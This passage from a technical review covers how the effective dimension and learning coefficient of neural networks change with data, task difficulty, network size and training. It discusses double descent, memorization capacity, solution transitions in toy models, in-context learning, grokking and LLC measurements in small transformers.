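For two of the MNIST networks, Chen and colleagues also measured the count from PAC-Bayes bounds, which is the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by the prior precision and n. To compute it, they approximated each trained network's Hessian in blocks, which ignores interactions between layers, and chose the prior precision that gave the tightest bound.

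The rank correlation between this count and the learning capacity was 0.99 for the fully connected network and 0.2 for LeNet. The LeNet correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

These correlations compare how the two measures change with dataset size. The fitted capacity can only rise with n, so a correlation near 1 means that the PAC-Bayes count also rose at almost every step. This is useful evidence for the fully connected network, because its count did not have to rise smoothly. For LeNet, the low correlation implies that the measured count did not rise steadily with n.

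The two measures were also similar in size, and both were far below the number of weights. This agreement is loose, because error bars as wide as LeNet's are too wide to show even the factor of two expected between the measures. Choosing a new prior precision for each network is another complication, because the threshold then changes for reasons other than n.

### Harder tasks determine more parameters

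The dimension depends on more than the number of examples. Chen and colleagues trained one architecture on artificial tasks of graded difficulty, using up to 50,000 examples for each. Every input had 200 components, and a fixed random network generated the labels. The variance of the inputs along the i-th direction was proportional to exp(−κi), so a larger κ concentrated the variation in fewer directions.

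| κ | Test accuracy | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 1,117 ± 221 |
| 1 | 93.9% | 870 ± 338 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 112 ± 39 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 70 ± 19 |

At κ = 10, the typical variation along the second direction is less than 1% of that along the first, so the task is almost one-dimensional. The capacity at κ = 1 is nearly eight times that at κ = 10, a difference well outside the error bars. The capacities at κ = 0.1 and κ = 1 are indistinguishable, and those at κ = 10 and κ = 20 can't be distinguished with much confidence.

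Randomizing the labels is another way to make a task harder. In *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier random-label test to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a local version of the box-counting dimension, which covers only a small ball around the trained weights instead of the whole parameter space. As they raised the share of random labels in steps from 20% to 100%, both the local dimension and the gap between training and test error rose. The networks had about 100,000 weights for MNIST and 10 million for CIFAR-10.

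### Larger networks can use fewer parameters

On a fixed dataset, test loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger. This pattern, called double descent, is puzzling if one measures complexity by counting weights, because the largest networks should then overfit the most.

Maddox and colleagues reproduced double descent with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach a training loss near zero, making them wider lowered both the Hessian effective dimension and the test loss. They argue that a network barely able to fit its training data needs very precise weights. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training is more likely to find one where the loss is flat in most directions.

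They found a similar relationship when they varied width and depth together. Among networks with training loss near zero, those with lower effective dimension had lower test loss. Wide, shallow networks had high effective dimension and high test loss, and greater depth helped lower both.

The ResNet18 dimensions range only from roughly 80 to 94. They could not have exceeded 100, because Maddox and colleagues used only the 100 largest eigenvalues and so left out the many weaker directions.

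Chen and colleagues studied double descent by plotting test loss against learning capacity instead of the number of weights. They used fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden units on MNIST, at dataset sizes from 200 to 50,000. At every size below 50,000, networks with higher capacity had higher test loss, and the double descent bump disappeared. At 50,000, there was no clear relationship. Capacity and test loss come from the same loss curves, so errors in those curves can affect both.

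Abbas and colleagues also found that the local effective dimension fell along with the test-error gap as they enlarged networks on both image datasets. However, they divided the dimension by the number of weights, so their result doesn't establish that larger networks have a smaller effective dimension. For example, if a network with 100,000 weights has a dimension of 20,000 and one with a million weights has a dimension of 50,000, the ratio falls from 20% to 5% even though the dimension more than doubles.

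They also did not retrain at different dataset sizes, and kept n at 60,000 in the comparisons above. In a separate calculation for an MNIST network with about 100,000 weights, they raised n in the formula 20-fold, from 500,000 to 10 million, and the dimension rose by only 45%, from 23,474 to 33,933. MNIST contains far fewer images than that, so this is growth with the weights held fixed.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related effect with a different measure, the effective rank of the features inside each layer. This is roughly the number of independent patterns in the layer's activity that are strong enough to matter. After a brief initial phase, the effective rank fell sharply during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It fell faster and further in larger networks, and in the largest ResNet it reached zero in most layers.

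Each of those runs used a fixed dataset, so longer training can reduce one kind of effective dimension even if a larger dataset would increase it.

### Sensitivity to individual labels

Degrees of freedom depend on how far each prediction moves with its own training label. Calculating them requires no curvatures, so they work for any training method. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) measured them in networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no labels. They repeatedly flipped about 10% of the labels, retrained the network, and recorded how the predictions moved, until they had flipped every label many times.

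The experiments used datasets of 200, 500 and 1,000 examples. For a given network and weight decay, the degrees of freedom generally rose slightly with the amount of data. The size of the network and the strength of the weight decay had much larger effects. Because the networks were tiny and the amount of data varied only fivefold, the results give little indication of a long-run growth law. However, the degrees of freedom were measured directly, without assuming that they must rise with data.

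Zhou and Landsittel also used a count based on cross-validation, defined as the log-likelihood of the training data under the fitted network minus the log-likelihood of the same data when each part is held out in turn. This count generally fell as the dataset grew, because predictions on held-out data improved. The two counts usually moved closer together as one rose and the other fell. They agreed best when a network of the same kind had generated the labels, so the fitted model could represent the true pattern.

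They also computed a third count, the null degrees of freedom. They trained networks on labels unrelated to the inputs and took twice the average gain in log-likelihood over a model that predicts only how common each label is. In an ordinary model with ample data, this count is about one per parameter.

The small networks exceeded that by a wide margin. With eight continuous inputs and ten hidden units, a network has 101 weights. On 200 examples with random labels, the results were:

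| Weight decay | Degrees of freedom from flipped labels | Cross-validation count | Null degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 178 | 404 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 143 | 224 | 188 |
| 0.1 | 116 | 149 | 157 |

All of these are higher than 101, whereas the Hessian effective dimension can't exceed the number of weights. A nonlinear network can change the shape of its hidden units to fit a particular set of labels, which makes it more flexible than a linear model with the same number of parameters. The cross-validation count is especially large because it also penalizes confident wrong predictions on held-out data. Stronger weight decay acts like a more precise prior and lowers all three counts.

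### Bits stored as the dataset grows

Researchers can also measure, in bits, how much information a network stores about its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a transformer can only predict them better than chance by memorizing them.

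Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The information a network has memorized is the total number of bits in the dataset minus the number needed to encode the dataset using the network's predictions. This is 704 bits per sequence for a network that predicts every token perfectly and zero for one that guesses uniformly.

As the dataset grew, the models memorized more information until they reached a ceiling proportional to their number of parameters. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Beyond that point, when more sequences were added, the model stored about the same number of bits in total but fewer per sequence.

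Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so precision alone does not set the limit. Morris and colleagues treat their values as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. One model's totals for the two largest datasets (4 and 8 million sequences) were below the ceiling when training ended, and the researchers expected these totals to rise with more training.

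The number of memorized bits, like the total information gained from data, doesn't give the number of determined directions. But the ceiling on memorized bits can be compared with the null degrees of freedom, because both are based on the gain in log-likelihood on patternless data. A ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter is 2.5 nats, and doubling that gives about 5 degrees of freedom per parameter. The small network above has 219 null degrees of freedom and 101 weights, or about 2 degrees of freedom per weight. It couldn't have had many more, because it had already memorized about 90% of the information in its 200 labels.

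Real text contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues separated memorization from general knowledge by comparing each network with a larger one trained on much more text. They counted information as memorized only if the larger network could not supply it. As the training set grew, the amount memorized rose and then fell, because the networks stored details of individual passages when the dataset was small but relied increasingly on patterns that also apply to other text when it was large.

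Double descent accompanied the change, this time as the size of the dataset varied. The test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store every example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

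Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model has almost no room to store new examples individually, so anything more it learns from additional text must come mainly from patterns the examples share.

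The ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't apply to every transformer or task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) repeated the random-data measurement with small two-layer transformers that had to memorize only one random label per input. They found about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier value.

They then tested whether this capacity predicts grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. The task was division modulo a prime number, which is like arithmetic on a clock with that many hours. When the prime is 113, half of all possible problems gives a training set of 6,328. Memorizing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, which would require roughly 55,000 parameters. If spare capacity were enough to cause grokking, networks above that size should memorize first and generalize later.

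Many networks with estimated capacities well above the size of the dataset still learned the general rule without any delay. The speed of memorization also mattered. The time needed to memorize random labels rose exponentially with the share of the capacity they filled. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, filling 10% takes about 37 passes through the data, while filling 50% takes about 3,100. Grokking began near the network size at which memorizing became as fast as learning the rule, though the predicted and observed sizes differed by a consistent offset.

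## Experiments in small models where a new solution takes over

The effective dimension can rise abruptly if the network changes solution, moving to a region of parameter space where it works differently. Researchers have studied such changes in networks small enough for them to write down and compare the competing solutions.

### The threshold data size

Suppose a network has a simple solution and a complex one. The complex solution's loss is lower by ΔL, and its learning coefficient is higher by Δλ. The free energy of the region around each solution is about n·L + λ·log n plus a constant, and the region with the lower free energy has more posterior weight. Subtracting one free energy from the other shows that the complex solution has more weight when

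n·ΔL > Δλ·log n + c

where c is the constant for the complex solution minus the constant for the simple one. The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only with its logarithm, so the complex solution has more weight once n is large enough. The threshold data size is the n at which the two sides are equal.

With Δλ = 5 and c = 0, the threshold is about 4,170 examples for a loss gain of 0.01 and about 54,500 for a gain of 0.001. A gain ten times smaller needs 13 times as much data, because log n also rises.

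The constant c includes the difference in prior density between the two solutions. If the prior makes the complex solution 22,000 times less plausible, c rises by 10. For a loss gain of 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the effect is:

| c | Threshold data size |
|---|---|
| −20 | 1,730 |
| −10 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 4,170 |
| 10 | 5,290 |
| 20 | 6,380 |

If c is below about −26, there is no threshold at all, because the complex solution has more weight at every n.

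The complex solution takes over abruptly. With c = 0 and a gain of 0.01, its share of the posterior rises from about 10% at 3,920 examples to 90% at 4,420. This 13% increase in data therefore raises the posterior average of the effective dimension, 2λ, by about 8, out of a total rise of 10.

The Bayesian model dimensionality would show a spike at the threshold rather than a step. The log-likelihoods of the two solutions differ there by n·ΔL, or about 42. When the posterior is split equally between them, this difference alone gives the log-likelihood a variance of about 435, so the dimensionality jumps to about 870 and then falls back. The height of the spike reflects the change of solution and is not a count of parameters.

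### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the threshold formula on a network with 18 parameters. Superposition means representing more features than there are hidden units. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero.

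Each input has two weights, drawn as an arrow in the plane, and a bias, which shifts the corresponding output. If two arrows are less than a right angle apart, each input also raises the other's output, and a negative bias suppresses this effect. Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when the arrows form certain regular polygons. In the hexagon, all six arrows point to corners, while in the pentagon only five do and the network ignores the remaining input. In a variant of the pentagon called 5+, the network always outputs the average value, 1/12, for the ignored input.

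| Solution | Learning coefficient | Effective dimension | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 14 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, 5+ variant | 8.5 | 17 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 17 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's dimension is 17 rather than 18 because rotating all the arrows together does not change the loss. In the plain pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more dimensions. A model that moves from the pentagon to the hexagon therefore learns to represent one more input and needs three more determined parameters to do so.

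For this move, ΔL is 0.02055 and Δλ is 1.5. The prior was a normal distribution with variance 1 on each parameter, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so c is about 2.75. Solving the formula gives a threshold of 601 examples, compared with about 445 if c is ignored.

Chen, Lau and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten random datasets for each size. They classified each sample by how many corners its arrows formed and how many of its biases were positive. The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, many samples were far from any known polygon, so the classification was unreliable in that range.

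The formula also correctly predicted that no transition would occur with only four inputs. In that case, a square reconstructs the data perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at every dataset size.

Chen, Lau and colleagues predicted the threshold of 601 from losses and coefficients that they derived mathematically instead of fitting to the samples. They could derive these only because they already knew both solutions. They also assumed that the constant came mainly from the prior, and they acknowledge that such terms are poorly understood.

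The close numerical agreement is less convincing because the paper's likelihood uses half the squared error, while the loss in the formula uses all of it. With the factor of one half included, the threshold would be about 1,320. Either the sampling used the full squared error, or the neglected parts of the constant happened to make up the difference.

### Transitions in data and transitions in training

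In the posterior experiments, the dataset grows and the weights are resampled at each size. When the dominant solution changes as the dataset grows, Chen, Lau and colleagues call the change a Bayesian transition. A dynamical transition happens during a single training run on a fixed dataset, when the network stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another.

The six-input network was trained by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. Fewer than a third of the 30 runs showed a transition. In those runs, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop. The estimator gave impossible negative values at the most degenerate squares, so the order of the estimates is more reliable than their size.

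*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent that learns to find cheese in a maze. Sudden drops in regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, came with sudden rises in the LLC.

Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions underlies every dynamical transition. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two between very degenerate squares. They don't propose that every Bayesian transition produces a dynamical one, and their results contradict that claim. Gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although at 1,000 examples the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times as much posterior weight.

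Even when both kinds of transition exist, the one in training can happen below the threshold data size. Some runs moved from the pentagon to the 5+ variant while training on 1,000 examples. By the formula, 5+ overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,600 examples, and at 1,000 the pentagon still has about 30 times as much posterior weight. Gradient descent made the move because the move lowered the loss, and ordinary training does not apply the posterior's full penalty for complexity. The number of training steps is therefore a poor substitute for n in the threshold formula.

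### Memorizing tasks or learning a general method

In-context learning is the ability to learn from examples in the input without any change to the model's weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied it in transformers trained on a simple regression problem (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Each training sequence contained 16 examples, and each example paired eight random numbers with a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight hidden weights defined the task, which stayed the same within a sequence and came from a fixed list of M tasks.

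A transformer can predict the sums in two ways. It can memorize the M tasks and average them, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far, which gives the lowest possible training loss. Or it can perform ridge regression, which also works on new tasks.

The trained transformers behaved like the memorizing solution when there were few tasks and like ridge regression when there were many. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more data eventually moved the predictions away from ridge regression, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved them closer.

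This threshold is a number of tasks, not a number of examples, and Raventós and colleagues found it by experiment. No theory had predicted its value. It depended on several features of the setup:

- A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold.
- Increasing the inputs per example from 8 to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time.
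- Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse.

The threshold formula suggests an explanation. A longer list of tasks takes more parameters to store, which raises Δλ. It also covers the range of possible tasks more densely, so ridge regression gets closer to the best achievable loss and ΔL shrinks. In the earlier example, where ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, doubling Δλ and halving ΔL raises the threshold data size from 4,170 to about 19,800.

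### Explaining the change by loss and complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used this trade-off to explain what happens during training. The study trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on nearly the same problem, using 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks. By the end of training, transformers given 128 tasks or fewer had memorized them, while those given 362 or more performed ridge regression. Transformers given 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorizing solution, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

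Carroll and colleagues reason that memorizing a short list of tasks is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network learns to memorize directly. With a longer list, memorizing is still more accurate but also more complex, so the network learns ridge regression first and switches to memorizing later. With a very long list, memorizing improves accuracy too little for the network to switch before training ends.

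If this is right, the LLC of the memorizing networks should rise with the number of tasks and cross the LLC of ridge regression about where the temporary ridge phase appears. Carroll and colleagues found both effects. But the LLC stopped rising above 32 tasks, and they suggest that the networks had memorized the longer lists of tasks incompletely.

LLC estimates made during training gave weaker support. With moderately few tasks, the LLC rose sharply at about the time a network moved away from ridge regression. With more tasks, the rise was faint or absent, and the LLC of every network declined late in training. The temporary ridge phase was already known, and Carroll and colleagues didn't use the formula to calculate when that phase would end, so their account is a qualitative explanation after the fact.

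A quantitative version came from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treated a network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictions. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

a·N^(1−α)·ΔL − complexity cost

where a is a constant and α is the loss exponent, the power at which the loss falls during training. The evidence grows more slowly than N because each further step changes the network less. They estimated the complexity of each solution by compressing its code and stored data into the smallest possible file. This avoids the difficulties of LLC sampling, but file size may not reflect how hard a transformer finds a solution to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

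The formula was tested on linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. In the urn task, the network can memorize the urns it has seen or count the colors drawn so far. Three numbers (α, a and an exponent in the complexity cost) were fitted using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the formula was then compared with networks trained under other conditions. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions, on average. In the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97.

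The formula predicts behavior under new conditions, but only after someone has identified both solutions and observed which one several networks adopt. It also predicts that the switch from general to memorizing behavior should be delayed more than proportionally as tasks are added, which Wurgaft and colleagues had not built in. If α were 0.5, a fourfold rise in the ratio of added complexity to loss reduction would delay the switch 16-fold, whereas the same rise in Δλ/ΔL increased n less than fivefold in the basic threshold formula. The measured delays in the urn task grew more than proportionally, although the last two points departed from the predicted curve.

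Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about networks trained on very many tasks. In the urn task, even these networks moved slowly toward memorizing, so the apparent threshold could be a very long delay. Raventós and colleagues had trained networks four times longer on the regression task, and the threshold did not move. That is weak evidence against a long delay, because a delay that grows faster than the number of tasks could easily require more than four times the training.

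There are also explanations other than the trade-off. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds. The first depends on speed, because memorizing takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general method forms in about the same time regardless. The second is probably a limit on how many tasks the network can represent. In a classification task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the strategy that eventually dominates can help the temporary one form, an effect missing from any formula that treats the solutions only as competing.

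### Grokking as a move to a simpler solution

Grokking goes in the opposite direction from the polygon and regression examples, because the model memorizes first and the general solution it finds later may be simpler. Carroll and colleagues point out that their trade-off doesn't cover a move to a simpler solution with the same loss. In that case, ΔL in the threshold formula is zero, so more data gives neither solution an advantage in fit.

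Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat grokking as a choice between basins, which are regions of low loss around different solutions. If two basins fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller learning coefficient has more posterior weight once the number of training examples is large. They trained two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs to do addition modulo 53. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden units and 100 random initializations.

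On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new sums climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC gave a signal of generalization even though Cullen and colleagues calculated it from the training data alone. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of curvature, also peaked before generalization, but it rose again afterward while the LLC kept falling. Someone relying on curvature alone would have concluded that the network was becoming more complex again.

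Cullen and colleagues also derived learning coefficients for each stage. For a clock with p hours and K hidden units, the coefficient of the general solution is K(3p − 1)/2, and they confirmed that the final LLC rises linearly with both p and K. The formulas don't show that generalizing lowers the coefficient, because with p = 53 and K = 1,024 the coefficient is 80,896 for the general solution and at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution.

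The formula for the memorizing solution holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two values are not comparable. The general value also assumes that every hidden unit does something different, and Cullen and colleagues note that a network with fewer distinct units would have a smaller coefficient. The coefficient would fall below 27,136 only if the network had fewer than about 344 distinct units. The evidence for a move to a simpler basin therefore comes from the measured decline in the LLC.

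The dataset size is fixed in these runs, so this is a transition in training. Cullen and colleagues explicitly separate the question of which basin has more posterior weight from when training reaches it, and they do not predict the timing.

Other experiments show that the time a network takes to start generalizing depends strongly on the amount of data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted power laws to this time in small networks doing clock arithmetic. It scaled as the −2.04 power of the amount of data and the −0.27 power of the network's capacity, so doubling the data cut the time to about a quarter, while doubling the capacity cut it by only about 17%. The exponents were fitted to finished runs, and the paper leaves open whether theory can derive the boundary between memorizing and generalizing.

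There is also a critical amount of data below which networks keep memorizing. One reason to expect this is that a memorizing network has to store more as the dataset grows, while the general rule stays the same size. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) found that the learning rate affects the outcome near this critical amount. With small learning rates, networks tended to stay in the general solution's basin, while larger rates more often led them to a solution that fit the training data but did not generalize. A threshold calculated from the posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it can't explain this difference.

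*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grokking is a true phase transition, which in physics becomes sharper as the system grows, or a gradual change, which does not. The paper used the number of hours on the clock as the size of the system. The results strongly disfavored a gradual change, with a difference of 16.8 on a standard score for comparing models, or a relative likelihood of about 4,400 to 1. They did not establish what type of phase transition it was.

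### Why training can stay behind

The threshold formula determines which solution has more posterior weight, but a network must also be able to reach that solution. If every route from the pentagon to the hexagon passes through weights whose loss is 0.005 above the pentagon's, the posterior density on that barrier is e^(−0.005n) times the density at the pentagon. This ratio is about 1 in 150 at 1,000 examples and 1 in 500 million at 4,000. More data therefore increases the hexagon's posterior weight relative to the pentagon's, but also makes the hexagon harder to reach.

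This problem occurs in the toy model even without gradient descent. When Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior at 4,000 examples, most of their six sampling runs started in the 5+ pentagon and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons mostly reflected where the runs had started. Even a method designed to follow the posterior can therefore miss a new solution at large n because its search doesn't reach it.

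Ordinary training has less of the noise that helps a network cross barriers between solutions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how transformers learn to copy earlier tokens and compares it with standard training. The two agreed partly because the researchers had discarded runs that got stuck at poor solutions. The posterior describes the limit of infinitely long noisy training, and the noise can be reduced to zero only after taking that limit. Removing the noise first can leave the network permanently in a local minimum.

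Some theoretical results narrow the gap. Levine cites Khan and Rue's derivation of stochastic gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian update. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found that the long-run result of training a simplified model matched an equilibrium theory, with separate memorizing and generalizing phases. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added noise drifts toward the more degenerate solutions among those with equal loss. This result fits grokking better than it fits the polygon transitions, in which the new solution has a lower loss and is less degenerate.

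The regression transformers are the clearest case of training that may have stayed behind. The memorizing solution has a lower loss for any finite list of tasks, so with enough data the posterior should eventually move to it if the network can represent it. Above the threshold number of tasks, the transformers stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and don't settle on one:

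- The network may lack the capacity to memorize that many tasks. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. But 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters, so storage alone seems unlikely to be the limit.
- Training may have been too short. The turn away from ridge regression came later as tasks were added, but near the threshold it was still well before the end of training.
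- The network may lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincided with a late decline in the LLC, and earlier work on a similar transformer had found many weights collapsing to zero at that stage.
- Gradient descent may simply follow different rules from the posterior.

Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks were in the same basin of the loss surface as a network trained on unlimited tasks, with no rise in training loss on the straight line between them. Large loss barriers separated the unlimited-task network from those trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. A network that reaches ridge regression early might therefore have no easy route to memorizing.

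Training networks from both sides of the threshold would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a network to memorize a list of tasks just shorter than the threshold, then gradually add tasks until the list is well above it. If the network kept memorizing and had a lower loss than one trained on the long list from the start, capacity could not be the limit, and the final solution would depend on the path training took.

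## Measurements on language models during training

No one has derived the exact learning coefficient of a transformer, so researchers test the sampling-based estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC) on simpler networks before applying it to language models.

### Tests of the estimator

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) shows that the estimator matches the known exact values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. About half the weight matrices in these networks had a random, often lower, rank, which makes the weights more redundant.

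They also ran two checks on small ReLU networks. In the first, on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, estimates from small random batches agreed almost exactly with those from a slower standard method that uses the full dataset at every step. In the second, they rescaled neighboring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as it should in theory, but only because they had set the sampler's step sizes by hand to compensate for the rescaling.

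Neither check shows that the estimates are correct for nonlinear networks, since two samplers can agree and both be wrong. Furman and Lau say no one can verify the estimates for such networks until someone derives the exact values.

A deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns in bursts, and each burst raises the rank of the function it computes. During training, the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. The loss curve alone shows these bursts, but it may not show them in a language model.

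### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes in a transformer with 3.4 million parameters. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile and estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run.

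They then smoothed the LLC curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it leveled off, meaning that its slope against the logarithm of training steps was close to zero. This gave five stages, which they compared with changes in the network's structure and behavior:

| Stage | Training steps | Tokens by the end | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
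| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. For example, once a rare surname has appeared in a text, the network can complete it much more accurately the next time. Induction heads depend on the previous-token heads that form in LM3, and together they make up the induction circuit.

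About 85% of the net rise in the LLC happens in the first 13% of training. The last stage uses two thirds of the tokens but adds only 1.8 to the LLC. At the resolution of these measurements, the number of determined parameters therefore grows much more slowly than the amount of text.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found stages LM1 to LM4 every time. In three runs, the final stage split further. The stage boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

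The LLC boundaries don't correspond exactly to when structures form. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in the network's outputs or attention patterns. In a one-layer version of the network, the changes that mark the end of LM1 also happened at step 900, but at the second LLC boundary rather than the first.

The small fall in LM3 is particularly hard to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may come from interactions between heads. But they used an nβ of about 22, so the estimate falls by 1.6 if the average loss of the samples falls by 0.07 relative to the loss at the checkpoint. Because the network was not at a minimum, the sampler could have found weights with a slightly lower loss during this stage. The stage appeared in all five runs, which makes random error unlikely but doesn't rule out a systematic error.

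The LLC fell much more in a second transformer, which had 52,000 parameters and learned to perform linear regression from examples in its input. Every training batch contained new examples. The LLC rose by 170 over the first 40,000 steps, then fell by 56 over the next 280,000, while the loss kept decreasing slightly. The amount of data seen grew eightfold during the fall, so an estimated effective dimension can shrink as a network sees more data.

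During this decline, many of the scaling weights in the network's normalization layers shrank to nearly zero. When a scaling weight is zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues think this probably explains part of the decline, but they did not establish that it was a cause. The trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries in this network.

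Researchers found all these stages after training had finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that no one has yet shown that the LLC can be used to predict a transition before it occurs.

### Following single attention heads

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which components are changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures the LLC of individual attention heads in the same two-layer transformer. For each head, the sampler varies only that head's weights and holds all the others fixed. Calculating the loss on a different kind of text measures how much the head's weights matter for that text.

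The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. A multigram is a common combination of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps between them. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorized more multigrams, while those with lower LLCs tended to follow simple rules such as induction.

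At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and found that the head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that no one had described before. They measured each head on text from a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From about stage LM3, the heads' LLCs on this text fell relative to those on ordinary text, including in first-layer heads that still helped predict multigrams. The researchers proposed that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the second layer.

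To test this, they examined a second-layer head that matches brackets. Interfering with the information it received from the first-layer multigram heads raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the predicted time. By the end of training, the same interference had little effect on brackets that were not nested. This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because a separate experiment supported a mechanism first proposed from LLC measurements.

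Wang and colleagues think a head with a higher LLC estimate probably has a higher true LLC, but they don't claim that the values themselves are accurate.

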